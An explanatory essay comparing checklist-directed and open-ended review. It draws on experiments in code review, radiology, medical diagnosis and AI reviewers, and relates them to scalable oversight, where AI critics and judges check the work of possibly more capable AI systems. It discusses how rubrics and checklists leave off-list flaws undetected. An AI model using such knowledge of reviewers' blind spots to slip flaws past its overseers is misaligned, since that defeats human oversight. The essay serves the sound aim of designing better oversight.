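# Checklist-directed versus open-ended review in human and AI oversight

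## What separates a checklist from open-ended review, and how is the difference measured?

Review is the examination of finished work for flaws before anyone relies on it. Radiologists review scans, auditors review accounts, programmers review one another's code, and both people and AI systems now review the output of AI systems. In directed review, the reviewer gets a list of specific flaws to check for, while in open-ended review the reviewer has no list and reports anything wrong. A list can help a reviewer find a flaw they would otherwise have missed, but it may also draw attention away from flaws its author didn't think of. Experiments in medicine, software and auditing bear on the size of each effect.

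In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers the same 160 lines of Java to review. The code registered new users of a web service and contained two security flaws that the researchers had planted. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break. Some developers received only a request to review the code. Others learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a vulnerability. The rest got the security instruction and a checklist, either 22 questions adapted from an industry guide or seven tailored to this code.

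| Instruction | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security, with 7 tailored questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the general instruction, and the checklists added no statistically detectable benefit beyond it. One developer who had not received the instruction admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Both checklists covered both planted flaws, and the researchers had cleared the code of other problems, so the experiment could not show whether developers with a checklist became worse at noticing anything else.

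### Between a list and no list

An on-list flaw is one named on the reviewer's checklist, and any other flaw is off-list. The boundary is slightly blurred because some items are more specific than others. "Check for logic errors", for example, covers many flaws but gives the reviewer very little help in finding them. Even with a specific item, the reviewer still has to judge whether something is a flaw. One of the developers with a checklist looked at MD5 and wrongly thought it was a good choice.

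Several common instructions fall between the two forms. The lightest is a general prompt to look harder. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015), Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues asked cardiology residents to check their own readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), sometimes with no further guidance and sometimes with a list of six features, such as rate and rhythm. Another is a procedure, which prescribes steps without naming any flaw. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues had some medical students list and rank every diagnosis they considered before choosing one, and gave others the same procedure with a list of 17 diagnoses.

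A reviewer can also be assigned a perspective. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had an AI model check backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have done on past prices. They gave the model the role of an auditor, a quantitative reviewer, a skeptical reviewer or a risk manager. The role hardly changed how many flaws the model found, but the number of sound backtests it wrongly flagged as flawed ranged from none to six out of 48.

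Some checklists also invite reviewers to report problems that aren't on the list. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a prompt that asked for significant issues "including but not limited to" eight named kinds, from runtime errors to naming conventions. It also describes a prompt that simply asked for a short analysis and a version restricted to security. Only an experiment with flaws outside the list can show whether such an invitation leads reviewers to look further or whether they stop at the last named item.

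The choice among these forms matters for scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for unaided people to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two usual definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it more briefly as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), typical proposals give the weaker overseer more computing power or have capable systems debate each other. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no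 documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, so their designs are not yet settled.

An AI critic, a model asked to find flaws in a piece of work, can search freely or work from a list. An AI judge, a model that grades work, can give an overall verdict or apply a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry weights. Designers cannot avoid this choice by asking the reviewer to check everything. Shin (2026) argues in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* that a system would have to analyze every input exhaustively to guarantee that it missed nothing critical, and that no deployed system can do this without tradeoffs. A checklist covers only the flaws its author could foresee, which is a problem when the system under review is more capable than the author.

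### Two effects, and an experiment that would separate them

The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that a reviewer reports. A checklist can change this rate both for flaws on the list and for flaws off it, so an overall rate is not enough. The gain, *g*, is the detection rate for on-list flaws with the list minus the rate for the same flaws without it. The loss, *l*, is the detection rate for off-list flaws without the list minus the rate with it. A loss is plausible because working through items takes time, a long list can look complete, and people can miss something fully visible while attending to another task, which is called inattentional blindness. Still, *l* could be zero, or even negative if a list prompts reviewers to search more carefully.

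Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, came close to measuring both. They gave each of 85 developers one of two pieces of Java code, each with three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one bug of the matching pair. In one piece of code, the comment concerned a missing check for empty inputs, which reviewers rarely look for. Reviewers found the other bug of that type in 13 of 21 reviews with the comment and 2 of 17 without it. They found the bug of a different type in 14 of 21 reviews (67%) with the comment and 14 of 17 (82%) without it. In the other piece of code, the comment concerned a mishandled corner case, which reviewers look for anyway, and it made no statistically detectable difference to either detection rate.

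The researchers concluded that such comments work as reminders and do not distract. The claim about distraction is stronger than their data from 38 developers support. The confidence interval for the effect on the odds of finding the unmentioned bug ran from a reduction of about 90% to a doubling, so the data are consistent with both a serious loss and no loss. A single comment is also a much lighter intervention than a checklist that a reviewer must complete.

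In a fuller test, experimenters would first seed the work with flaws, because they can count misses only among flaws they know about. They would write two lists, each naming half of the seeded flaws, and give each list to half of the directed reviewers. Every flaw would then be on-list for some reviewers and off-list for others, so a difference in difficulty between the halves would not be mistaken for an effect of the list. Kämmer and colleagues used two such lists, one with the correct diagnoses for three of the six cases and the other with those for the remaining three. A comparison group would review the same work for the same length of time without a list. Everyone would also review clean copies, so that the experimenters could count false alarms, which are reports of flaws that are not there.

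Clean copies take effort to produce. Ulesov and colleagues built theirs from scratch, pairing each of 48 flawed backtests with a sound one that differed in a single detail of method. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent scientific preprints and also had AI reviewers read the originals. Real documents contain mistakes of their own, so a complaint about an original could be correct, and panels of AI models and mechanical checks had to decide which complaints were false. The researchers graded the planted errors from subtle to blatant and put at most four in any copy, to stay near the error density of a typical paper. They concede that the mix of errors may not match what occurs naturally, which is a standing weakness of seeded flaws.

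The comparison is easier with AI reviewers because the same model can review the same item under both instructions with no memory of the first attempt. Shin measures the loss under a checklist this way, counting only items that the model reports under the open instruction. This filter excludes flaws that the model cannot spot at all, but it also means that the measured gap can never be negative and that ordinary variation between two runs will increase it.

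### What else changes when a reviewer gets a list

Reviewers with a list tend to take longer. Students in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 2 minutes 59 seconds on a case without a list, 3 minutes 52 seconds when the list included the correct diagnosis, and 4 minutes 20 seconds when it did not. The 16 residents studied by Sibbald and colleagues corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the six-item list and 0.04 with the general prompt, but spent 32 seconds checking instead of 21. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time could explain the whole benefit. Their eye-tracking data give some reason to doubt this, because residents with the list also examined individual parts of the tracing more closely. Giving both groups equal time would have settled the question.

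A checklist also leads reviewers to expect flaws, and that expectation alone can change what they see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Cancer still appeared in about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. Later, six of the fourteen radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the laboratory, without a checklist in either setting. The two settings differed in other ways, but the expectation of finding cancer is the most likely cause. A fair comparison group for a checklist therefore needs to know that flaws are present, without knowing which ones. Braz and colleagues came close to this by telling some developers to look for security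 issues, and those developers did about as well as the ones given checklists.

The remaining confound is a lower threshold for reporting. A reviewer who flags every line misses nothing, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". Signal detection theory deals with this by separating sensitivity, how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, from the criterion, how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting a flaw. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI overseers. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *z* for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

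sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A reviewer with a lower criterion reports more readily. In the mammogram experiment, the false-alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the laboratory. Combined with the hit rates, these give a criterion of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 1.37 in ordinary work, compared with −0.28 and 1.79 in the laboratory. The radiologists apparently reported more readily in the laboratory and may also have discriminated better, though the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

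Instructions to AI reviewers can produce the same ambiguity. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate prompts led models to reject more correct programs, even where the models also accepted fewer faulty ones. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), the added context moved the criterion the other way, toward flagging less, in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable gain in sensitivity.

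The backtest experiment had a different outcome. Without a list, the main model found 35 of 48 flawed programs and wrongly accused 45 of 48 sound ones. With a list of eight possible flaws, it found all 48 and wrongly accused 10. Adding a note that sound programs were common reduced the false alarms to zero. A shift in threshold cannot explain why detections rose while false alarms fell, because it moves both in the same direction. A weaker model with the same list and note also found all 48 flawed programs but wrongly accused 38 of the 48 sound ones, so detection rate alone would not have distinguished the two models.

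### When a list finds more in total

Given trustworthy values for *g* and *l*, the total depends on coverage, *c*, the share of the flaws present that the list names. The list gains *g* on that share and loses *l* on the rest, so it finds more overall when

*c* × *g* > (1 − *c*) × *l*, which is the same as *c* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

In an invented example, open-ended review finds 50% of all flaws, while reviewers with a list find 80% of the flaws on it and 30% of the rest. Then *g* is 30 points, *l* is 20 points, and break-even coverage is 20/50, or 40%. If the work has 100 flaws, reviewers find 50 without a list. With a list that names 60 of the flaws, they find 48 + 12 = 60. With a list that names only 20, they find 16 + 24 = 40, which is fewer than with no list.

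The comment about empty inputs in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues is a rough real example. The gain was about 50 points and the apparent loss about 16, so break-even coverage was about 24%. If the true loss was zero, any coverage would be enough. If the comment had been about something reviewers already check, *g* would have been small and break-even coverage much higher, so a list helps most when it names what people habitually overlook.

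Experimenters determine the coverage in their experiments. Braz and colleagues and Ulesov and colleagues planted only flaws that were on the list, so coverage was 100% and the list could not do worse than open-ended review by omitting a flaw. Outside the laboratory, coverage is usually unknown. *g* and *l* are not fixed either, because adding items raises coverage but leaves less attention for each one. The formula also doesn't account for the harm false alarms do, and it compares only a single review of each kind, whereas an overseer who can make several passes may divide them between the two.

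Coverage should also be weighted by harm. Suppose a piece of work has nine minor flaws, with a harm of 1 each, and one severe flaw, with a harm of 21. A list that names only the minor flaws covers 90% of the flaws but 30% of the harm. At the invented rates above, reviewers with this list would find more flaws on average (7.5, against 5 without it) but catch less harm (13.5 units, against 15).

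## Do experts told to look for one thing miss others in plain sight?

Reviewers with a checklist can find less in total than open-ended reviewers only if the list makes them worse at noticing what it omits. The best-known evidence that a narrow task can do this comes from *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999). The experimenters filmed two teams of three passing basketballs, one team in white shirts and one in black, and asked each viewer to count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman carrying an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla costume spent five seconds walking through the game. The experimenters then asked increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen the gorilla or the woman with the umbrella. Of 192 viewers, 46% had not noticed her.

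The intruder was easy to see, since people who watched a 1970s version of the film by the psychologist Ulric Neisser without counting always noticed the woman with the umbrella. Simons and Chabris also found that harder counting made people notice less. When people kept a single count, 64% saw the intruder, compared with 45% when they counted bounced and thrown passes separately. In the version that later became famous, the gorilla stops and thumps its chest. Only 12 people watched that version in the original experiment, and half of them missed the gorilla.

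The team viewers followed also mattered. Of those counting the black team's passes, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. Psychologists call what a person is prepared to notice an attentional set. *How not to be Seen* (Most and colleagues, 2001) studied it with moving shapes on a screen and found that the more an unexpected object resembled the shapes people were tracking, the more likely they were to notice it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), recounts that people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed a dark gray object more often than a light gray one, while the reverse was true of people tracking white shapes. About 30% of people missed a red cross.

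A checklist could create an attentional set too. Reviewers would still notice off-list flaws that resemble the listed ones but would miss flaws of a different kind. The analogy is imperfect, because *Similarity of an unexpected object to the attended and ignored objects* attributes the similarity effect almost entirely to how much the object differs from what people are ignoring. The basketball viewers had to ignore a whole team, whereas nobody tells a reviewer with a checklist to ignore anything. A checklist may therefore cause fewer misses than the film suggests.

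Adding a missed item to the checklist doesn't solve the problem. In 2010, Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who already expected a gorilla. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, they watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events.

### Radiologists looking for lung nodules

Radiologists spend years learning to spot small abnormalities, but they can miss something much larger when they are searching for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans (stacks of cross-sectional X-ray images) for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly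 at its location, so a record of where they looked would not have revealed that they missed it.

The experiment had no group with an open-ended instruction. In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argue that radiologists told to look for something unusual would presumably have found the gorilla. That is plausible, but a survey that Hults and colleagues describe gives some reason for doubt. It asked 699 anesthesiologists and residents to highlight remarkable findings in simulated surgical cases. One chest X-ray had a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 people (4.9%) reported it. This gorilla may have been harder to see, though, and participants also had medical histories and test results to review.

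In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) used abnormalities that matter to patients instead of a gorilla, which radiologists are not responsible for finding. They asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to click on every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in seven chest scans. The instructions did not mention other abnormalities. The last scan came from a real patient and also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across. The mass appeared in 17 of the 66 slices and was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. After the last scan, the researchers asked whether it had seemed different from the others, whether it contained any other medically relevant findings, and whether it showed signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes.

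Thirty-three radiologists (66%) missed the mass and 15 (30%) missed the lymph nodes. The true rates may be slightly higher, because three of the 17 who said yes when asked directly about breast cancer had said no to at least one of the more general questions, and the direct question may have prompted them. Hults and colleagues suggest that radiologists missed the mass more often than the lymph nodes because it lay outside the chest wall and they were searching for nodules inside it.

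Experience did not predict who missed the mass. The radiologists who missed it had practiced about as long as those who reported it and found lung nodules at a similar rate, and chest specialists did no better than the rest. Other studies had mixed results. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But in a video of an operation, only 42% of anesthesiologists noticed the patient's head move, compared with 83% of medical students, perhaps because the anesthesiologists were concentrating on heart and breathing problems.

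Hults and colleagues doubt that most of these medical misses are strictly inattentional blindness, which requires the object to be entirely unexpected. A radiologist looking for nodules knows that a chest scan may show other diseases. The distinction may affect the remedy. Tests of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect, but hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected. If reviewers are missing things that are truly unexpected, hiring more attentive reviewers will not help much, and Hults and colleagues suggest adding a review by people with different expectations or goals.

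### The second group also had a list

Williams and colleagues ran a second study to measure how often radiologists detected the mass and the lymph nodes when they were not looking only for nodules. These radiologists ticked boxes on a list that named both findings, along with lung nodules, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and "no major findings". The experiment therefore compares a list of one abnormality with a list of five. It has no open-ended group, although the abstract's description of the second group as "searching for a broader range of abnormalities" could suggest one.

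| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark every lung nodule | Tick which of five named abnormalities are present |
| Radiologists | 50 | 30 |
| Residents and fellows | 26 (52%) | 10 (33%) |
| Chest specialists | 20 (40%) | 5 (17%) |
| Scans | 7 | 2 |
| Setting | In person, with an eye tracker | Online, on their own devices |
| Missed the breast mass | 33 (66%) | 1 (3%) |
| Missed the enlarged lymph nodes | 15 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

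The other differences in the table complicate the comparison. The first group had marked nodules in six scans before reaching the important one, which could have formed a habit. The second group saw only one other scan. These differences seem very unlikely to explain a fall in misses from 66% to 3%. They could explain more of the smaller gap for the lymph nodes, which was at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

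Even if the whole gap for the breast mass came from the lists, it would not reveal the loss, *l*. The mass was off-list for the first group, who found it 34% of the time, and on-list for the second, who found it 97% of the time. Let *U* be the unknown percentage of radiologists who would have found it in an open-ended review. Then

*g* = 97 − *U* and *l* = *U* − 34,

so *g* + *l* is 63 points whatever the value of *U*. If 90% would have found the mass without a list, the nodule task cost 56 points, naming the mass gained only 7, and break-even coverage is 56/63, or 89%. If only 40% would have found it, the loss is 6 points, the gain is 57, and break-even coverage is about 10%. The same results could therefore support nearly opposite advice about checklists.

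Ordinary clinical reading gives a rough idea of *U*. A scan usually comes with a medical question, but hospitals also expect radiologists to report other significant findings, and *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that their training prepares them to do so. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examined 84 breast cancers visible on chest scans taken before the patients were diagnosed. The radiologists who originally read the scans missed 64.3% of the cancers. Three radiologists who reread scans knowing that the patients were later diagnosed with breast cancer were 81% to 90% accurate. Lesions under 9 mm were among those most often missed, so the original readers' detection rate probably underestimates how often radiologists would notice a 9.1 cm mass.

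Hults and colleagues cite a similar comparison using MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Specialists doing a routine reading found lesions in 39 patients (65%), while two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found them in an average of 55.5 (93%). Without the false-alarm rates, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a greater readiness to report lesions. Still, both comparisons suggest that naming an abnormality helps considerably, even compared with a fairly open reading. If the same holds for the breast mass, much of the 63-point difference is a gain from naming the mass, and the loss from directing readers to look for something else is smaller than the headline figure of 66% implies.

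Another experiment in the same review tested the loss more directly. Researchers told 18 radiologists that a set of abdominal scans came from liver donors and told 19 others that they came from kidney donors, much like giving each group a different checklist. Everyone read four normal scans, two scans with liver abnormalities, and two with kidney abnormalities, and reported any region that concerned them. Each abnormality was in the emphasized organ for about half of the readers and outside it for the rest. Readers searched the emphasized organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities there. Overall, they found 44% of the abnormalities.

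With so few readers and only four abnormalities, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in detection. The readers were also free to report anything, and being told that a patient is a donor is a much weaker instruction than "mark all nodules". The contrast with the breast-mass experiment suggests that readers miss more when they are told to look for only one thing than when the emphasis merely changes.

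### Finding one abnormality and missing the next

The scan with the breast mass also contained 11 lung nodules, which may have made the mass easier to miss. Radiologists who have found one abnormality are less likely to report another, an effect called satisfaction of search. Experimenters measure this effect by adding a simulated nodule to chest X-rays and comparing how well radiologists detect the other abnormalities with and without the nodule.

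A checklist seems a natural remedy because it makes the reader keep looking after the first finding. *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, by Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, supported this idea. When 20 readers described aloud where they were directing their attention, satisfaction of search unexpectedly disappeared. The researchers suspected that the readers had developed informal checklists to help them talk through the image.

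Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, tested a formal checklist with 20 readers and 57 of the same X-rays. Adding a nodule again had no detectable effect on how well readers found the other abnormalities, but their overall accuracy was lower, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.75 in the experiment with spoken descriptions. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which can be understood as the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The researchers concluded that the evidence did not justify recommending a checklist for this purpose. The comparison was with readers who were talking through their search, so it doesn't show how much the checklist reduced accuracy relative to ordinary silent reading.

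The items on this checklist were parts of the body, such as the lungs, heart and bones, so it was closer to a search procedure than to a list of flaws. We can therefore learn little from the result about flaws that a list leaves out. But a list might harm review in another way. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) suggests that the printed booklet drew readers' eyes away from the image and imposed an order that some of them did not normally follow.

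In that later experiment, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists speak the checklist aloud so that they could keep looking at the image. Satisfaction of search still occurred. When a nodule was added, readers correctly reported an average of 17 other abnormalities, down from 21, but their false reports of such abnormalities also fell, from 17 to 13. Because both numbers fell, readers seem mainly to have become more reluctant to report. Some may have seen a second abnormality and decided it was not worth mentioning. Every reader used the checklist, so the evidence that it failed to help comes from a comparison with an earlier experiment that had found the same reluctance.

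### Students who never plotted their data

A narrow task can also keep a reviewer from taking the step that would reveal a flaw. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. One group had three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differed in average number of steps. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving.

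Students without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (*p* = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost *five* times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 30% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, for example, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 67% of the others did, a little over twice the rate. With only 33 students, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

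Felin and colleagues object that the gorilla had no bearing on health, and that missing it was like a meteorologist failing to notice a gorilla-shaped cloud. They also compare the experiment to a magician's misdirection and argue that nobody can explore data without expecting some things to matter. Yanai and Lercher, in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), reply that distraction was what they wanted to test, and that the gorilla was only there to show whether students had plotted the data. This answers the complaint about relevance, because a plot can also reveal outliers and errors. But it means that the experiment is not really about inattentional blindness, since the gorilla was never in front of the students who skipped the plot.

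After their specific tasks, the students with hypotheses were also asked whether they could conclude anything else from the data. This open question did not close the gap, although radiologists reading donors' scans seemed to manage well with a similar invitation. One reason may be effort, since the students had three tests to run and could complete them all without making a plot. Those with hypotheses also appeared more likely to give up early or never start, but that difference was not statistically significant.

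## Do diagnostic checklists help when the right answer is not on them?

Every group in the breast-mass experiment searched with a list, so the experiment could not separate how much listing an abnormality helps from how much omitting it hurts. Experiments on diagnosis can separate the two by including people who have no list. Researchers compare these people's answers with those of doctors or students who get a list of possible diagnoses, which omits the right one for some patients.

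Unlike these lists, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, the best known in medicine, names actions, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first incision. Eight hospitals around the world recorded fewer deaths and complications after adopting it in 2007 and 2008, but hospitals in Ontario saw no significant change when they adopted it later. Both results are weak evidence about whether checklists help people find flaws, because a surgical team can write down every step it needs to take, whereas Kämmer and colleagues point out that no practical list can hold every relevant diagnosis.

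### Six patients who were short of breath

Kämmer and colleagues ran the most direct test. They asked 90 students in the fourth year of a six-year medical course in Berlin to each diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. An actor played the patients in short videos. The students could then order any of 30 tests, from a pulse reading to a chest X-ray, before entering a diagnosis.

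A control group of 30 students did only that. Another 31 also wrote down every diagnosis they considered and ranked them. The remaining 29 did the same writing and ranking, but were also given one of two lists of 17 diagnoses. Each list included the right answer for a different three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the right answer might not be on their list.

| | No list | Wrote down alternatives | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
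|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis among those written down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Average confidence (scale of 10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |

After adjustment for case difficulty, a list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). A list without the right diagnosis lowered accuracy by an adjusted 3 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 15 to a rise of 9. The data are therefore consistent with the omission doing no harm, and also with a loss more than half as large as the gain from a list that included the diagnosis.

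If the loss is real, the middle row of the table hints at the cause. Students with an incomplete list wrote down the right diagnosis about as often as students who had only the writing task (66% and 69%), but they were less likely to settle on it in the end (43% and 53%). This difference could be chance, but it suggests that the list made its own entries look more plausible without stopping students from thinking of other diagnoses.

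Diagnosis may be a harsher test of checklists than most review, because a student who settles on a listed diagnosis has to reject the unlisted one, while a reviewer can report both listed and unlisted flaws. But diagnosis leaves out the risk that reviewers will stop looking once they have worked through the list. The students could not simply stop there, because they had a specific complaint to explain.

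The lists raised confidence by about 10 points after adjustment, whether or not they included the right answer. Students with an incomplete list were more confident than the control group but no more accurate. The lists also did not lead students to seek more evidence, as the groups ordered similar numbers of tests, and the tests were about equally relevant.

### How complete the list needs to be

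Coverage here is the share of patients whose diagnosis is on the list. Compared with no list, the observed gain was 26 points and the observed loss was 6, so the break-even coverage is 6/32, or about 19%. Compared with writing down alternatives, the gain was 22 points and the loss was 10, so the break-even coverage is about 31%. The experiment's lists covered half the patients, and the students who used them were right 59% of the time overall, more often than either of the other groups.

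These thresholds are uncertain because the loss is uncertain. With the adjusted gain of 23 points and the largest loss in the confidence interval, 15 points, break-even coverage is 39%.

A real list of 17 causes of breathlessness would probably pass even the stricter threshold, because its author would start with the common ones. To create omissions, the researchers had to leave out diagnoses that an ordinary list would almost certainly include, such as pneumonia, which students identified 91% of the time. Real lists are more likely to leave out rare conditions, which doctors often miss anyway. Those omissions can therefore turn fewer correct diagnoses into wrong ones, although each error may matter more to the patient.

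Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, studied naturally occurring omissions. They gave 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital 16 case histories of real patients and two minutes to suggest up to three diagnoses for each. Half the doctors also saw ten diagnoses that AI software had generated from the patient's history. The researchers chose eight cases in which the software had listed the right diagnosis and eight in which it had not.

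When the right diagnosis was on the list, doctors with the list found it 84% of the time, and those without it 73%. When the right diagnosis was missing, doctors with the list found it 31% of the time, and those without it 39%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these results imply that the list would break even if it included the right diagnosis in a little over 40% of cases. This threshold is higher than in the student experiment because the list helped less when it included the right diagnosis.

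The software added less partly because it and the doctors tended to succeed on the same patients. Unaided doctors got 73% of the cases the software covered right, and 39% of those it missed. A list with 50% coverage helps less when it mostly names diagnoses its reader would have thought of anyway, so coverage alone is a poor measure of a list's usefulness.

The doctors' mistakes also fit the idea that a list makes the diagnoses on it more attractive. In 15% of the answers from doctors with a list, every diagnosis given was wrong and came from the list. The figure was 25% for interns and 9% for fully trained doctors. Some doctors would no doubt have made the same mistakes without the list, so these figures overstate how often it misled them.

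### Mixed results with other lists

A list of possible diagnoses can apparently do harm even when the reader doesn't need it. In *Effects of the use of differential diagnosis checklist and general de-biasing checklist*, Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) asked 188 medical students for their three most likely diagnoses immediately after reading each of five cases. The students then revised their answers after reading a list of possible diagnoses and a general checklist about avoiding reasoning errors, in one order or the other. The list of diagnoses raised average scores from 8.25 to 8.77 in one group and from 7.21 to 7.96 in the other. But the improvement came from difficult cases, and in easy cases the students gave fewer correct diagnoses after reading the list.

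Perhaps the list made students doubt first answers that were already right. Kämmer and colleagues did not find this pattern, and in their experiment the benefit extended to easier cases. The question matters because researchers usually test checklists on difficult cases, where there are many errors to correct, but in Dutch general practice at least a third of ECGs are normal.

A review by AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, separates checklists that supply medical content from those that guide the thinking process. It found the content lists more promising, though it called the evidence relatively thin. Most studies of process lists found no significant effect. One process list, SLOW, prompts doctors to consider whether they are sure, what data are lacking, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what else the problem could be. It did not improve accuracy in a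 randomized trial.

In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, Chew, Van Merrienboer and Durning (2017) taught a similar memory aid to some of 88 final-year students. Those students did better than the others on the first half of a later test but not on the second, and their total scores were not significantly higher. The researchers suspect that the effort of using the aid gradually offset its benefit. These results, and the small effect of asking students to write down alternatives, give little reason to expect that adding "what else could it be?" to an incomplete list will make up for its gaps. However, none of the experiments compared an incomplete list that included this question with the same list without it.

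Experiments with ECGs used checklists of features to examine, such as rate, rhythm and the intervals between waves. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer had 15 cardiology fellows interpret 12 difficult ECGs, then check half of their interpretations with a list and half without. The fellows corrected 19% of their errors with the list and 2% without it. Checking with the list improved 19 of 89 interpretations and made 4 worse, while checking without it improved 8 and made 7 worse. The fellows also spent longer checking with the list, 63 seconds instead of 35.

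Later experiments found less benefit from checklists. In *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014), Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer gave a similar list to 44 people, from medical students to cardiology fellows, who corrected about 6% of their errors. Nobody in that experiment checked their work without a list, so some of this small improvement may have come from looking a second time. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019) tested a content list and a process list on 40 residents and 21 cardiology fellows. Neither list reduced errors overall, although the lists may have helped the novices.

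The newest of these experiments also found no benefit. Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, asked 31 pediatricians to interpret ten children's ECGs, five of which showed a risk of sudden death. Seventeen had a list of ten warning signs. They recognized 73% of the dangerous ECGs and correctly cleared 83% of the others, while those without the list recognized 79% and cleared 80%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

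Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist cannot make up for a lack of expertise. That is plausible for people who don't know how to interpret the features on the list, but the evidence on how experience affects the benefit is inconsistent. Cardiology fellows benefited most clearly in the 2013 experiment, while the 2014 and 2019 experiments gave weak signs of more benefit for beginners.

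The ECG results are better evidence about how a list helps than about how it hurts. A list of features directs the reader to each part of the tracing, and so to most abnormalities. The pediatricians' list came closer to a list of specific flaws. One of the dangerous ECGs showed frequent extra heartbeats, which had no item of their own. It could have been a small test of an off-list finding, but the researchers reported accuracy by risk category instead.

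### Trials with real patients

A doctor with a real patient has to work out which facts matter and collect them, often while looking after other patients. Written cases remove most of that work, which may be why checklists look more useful in them.

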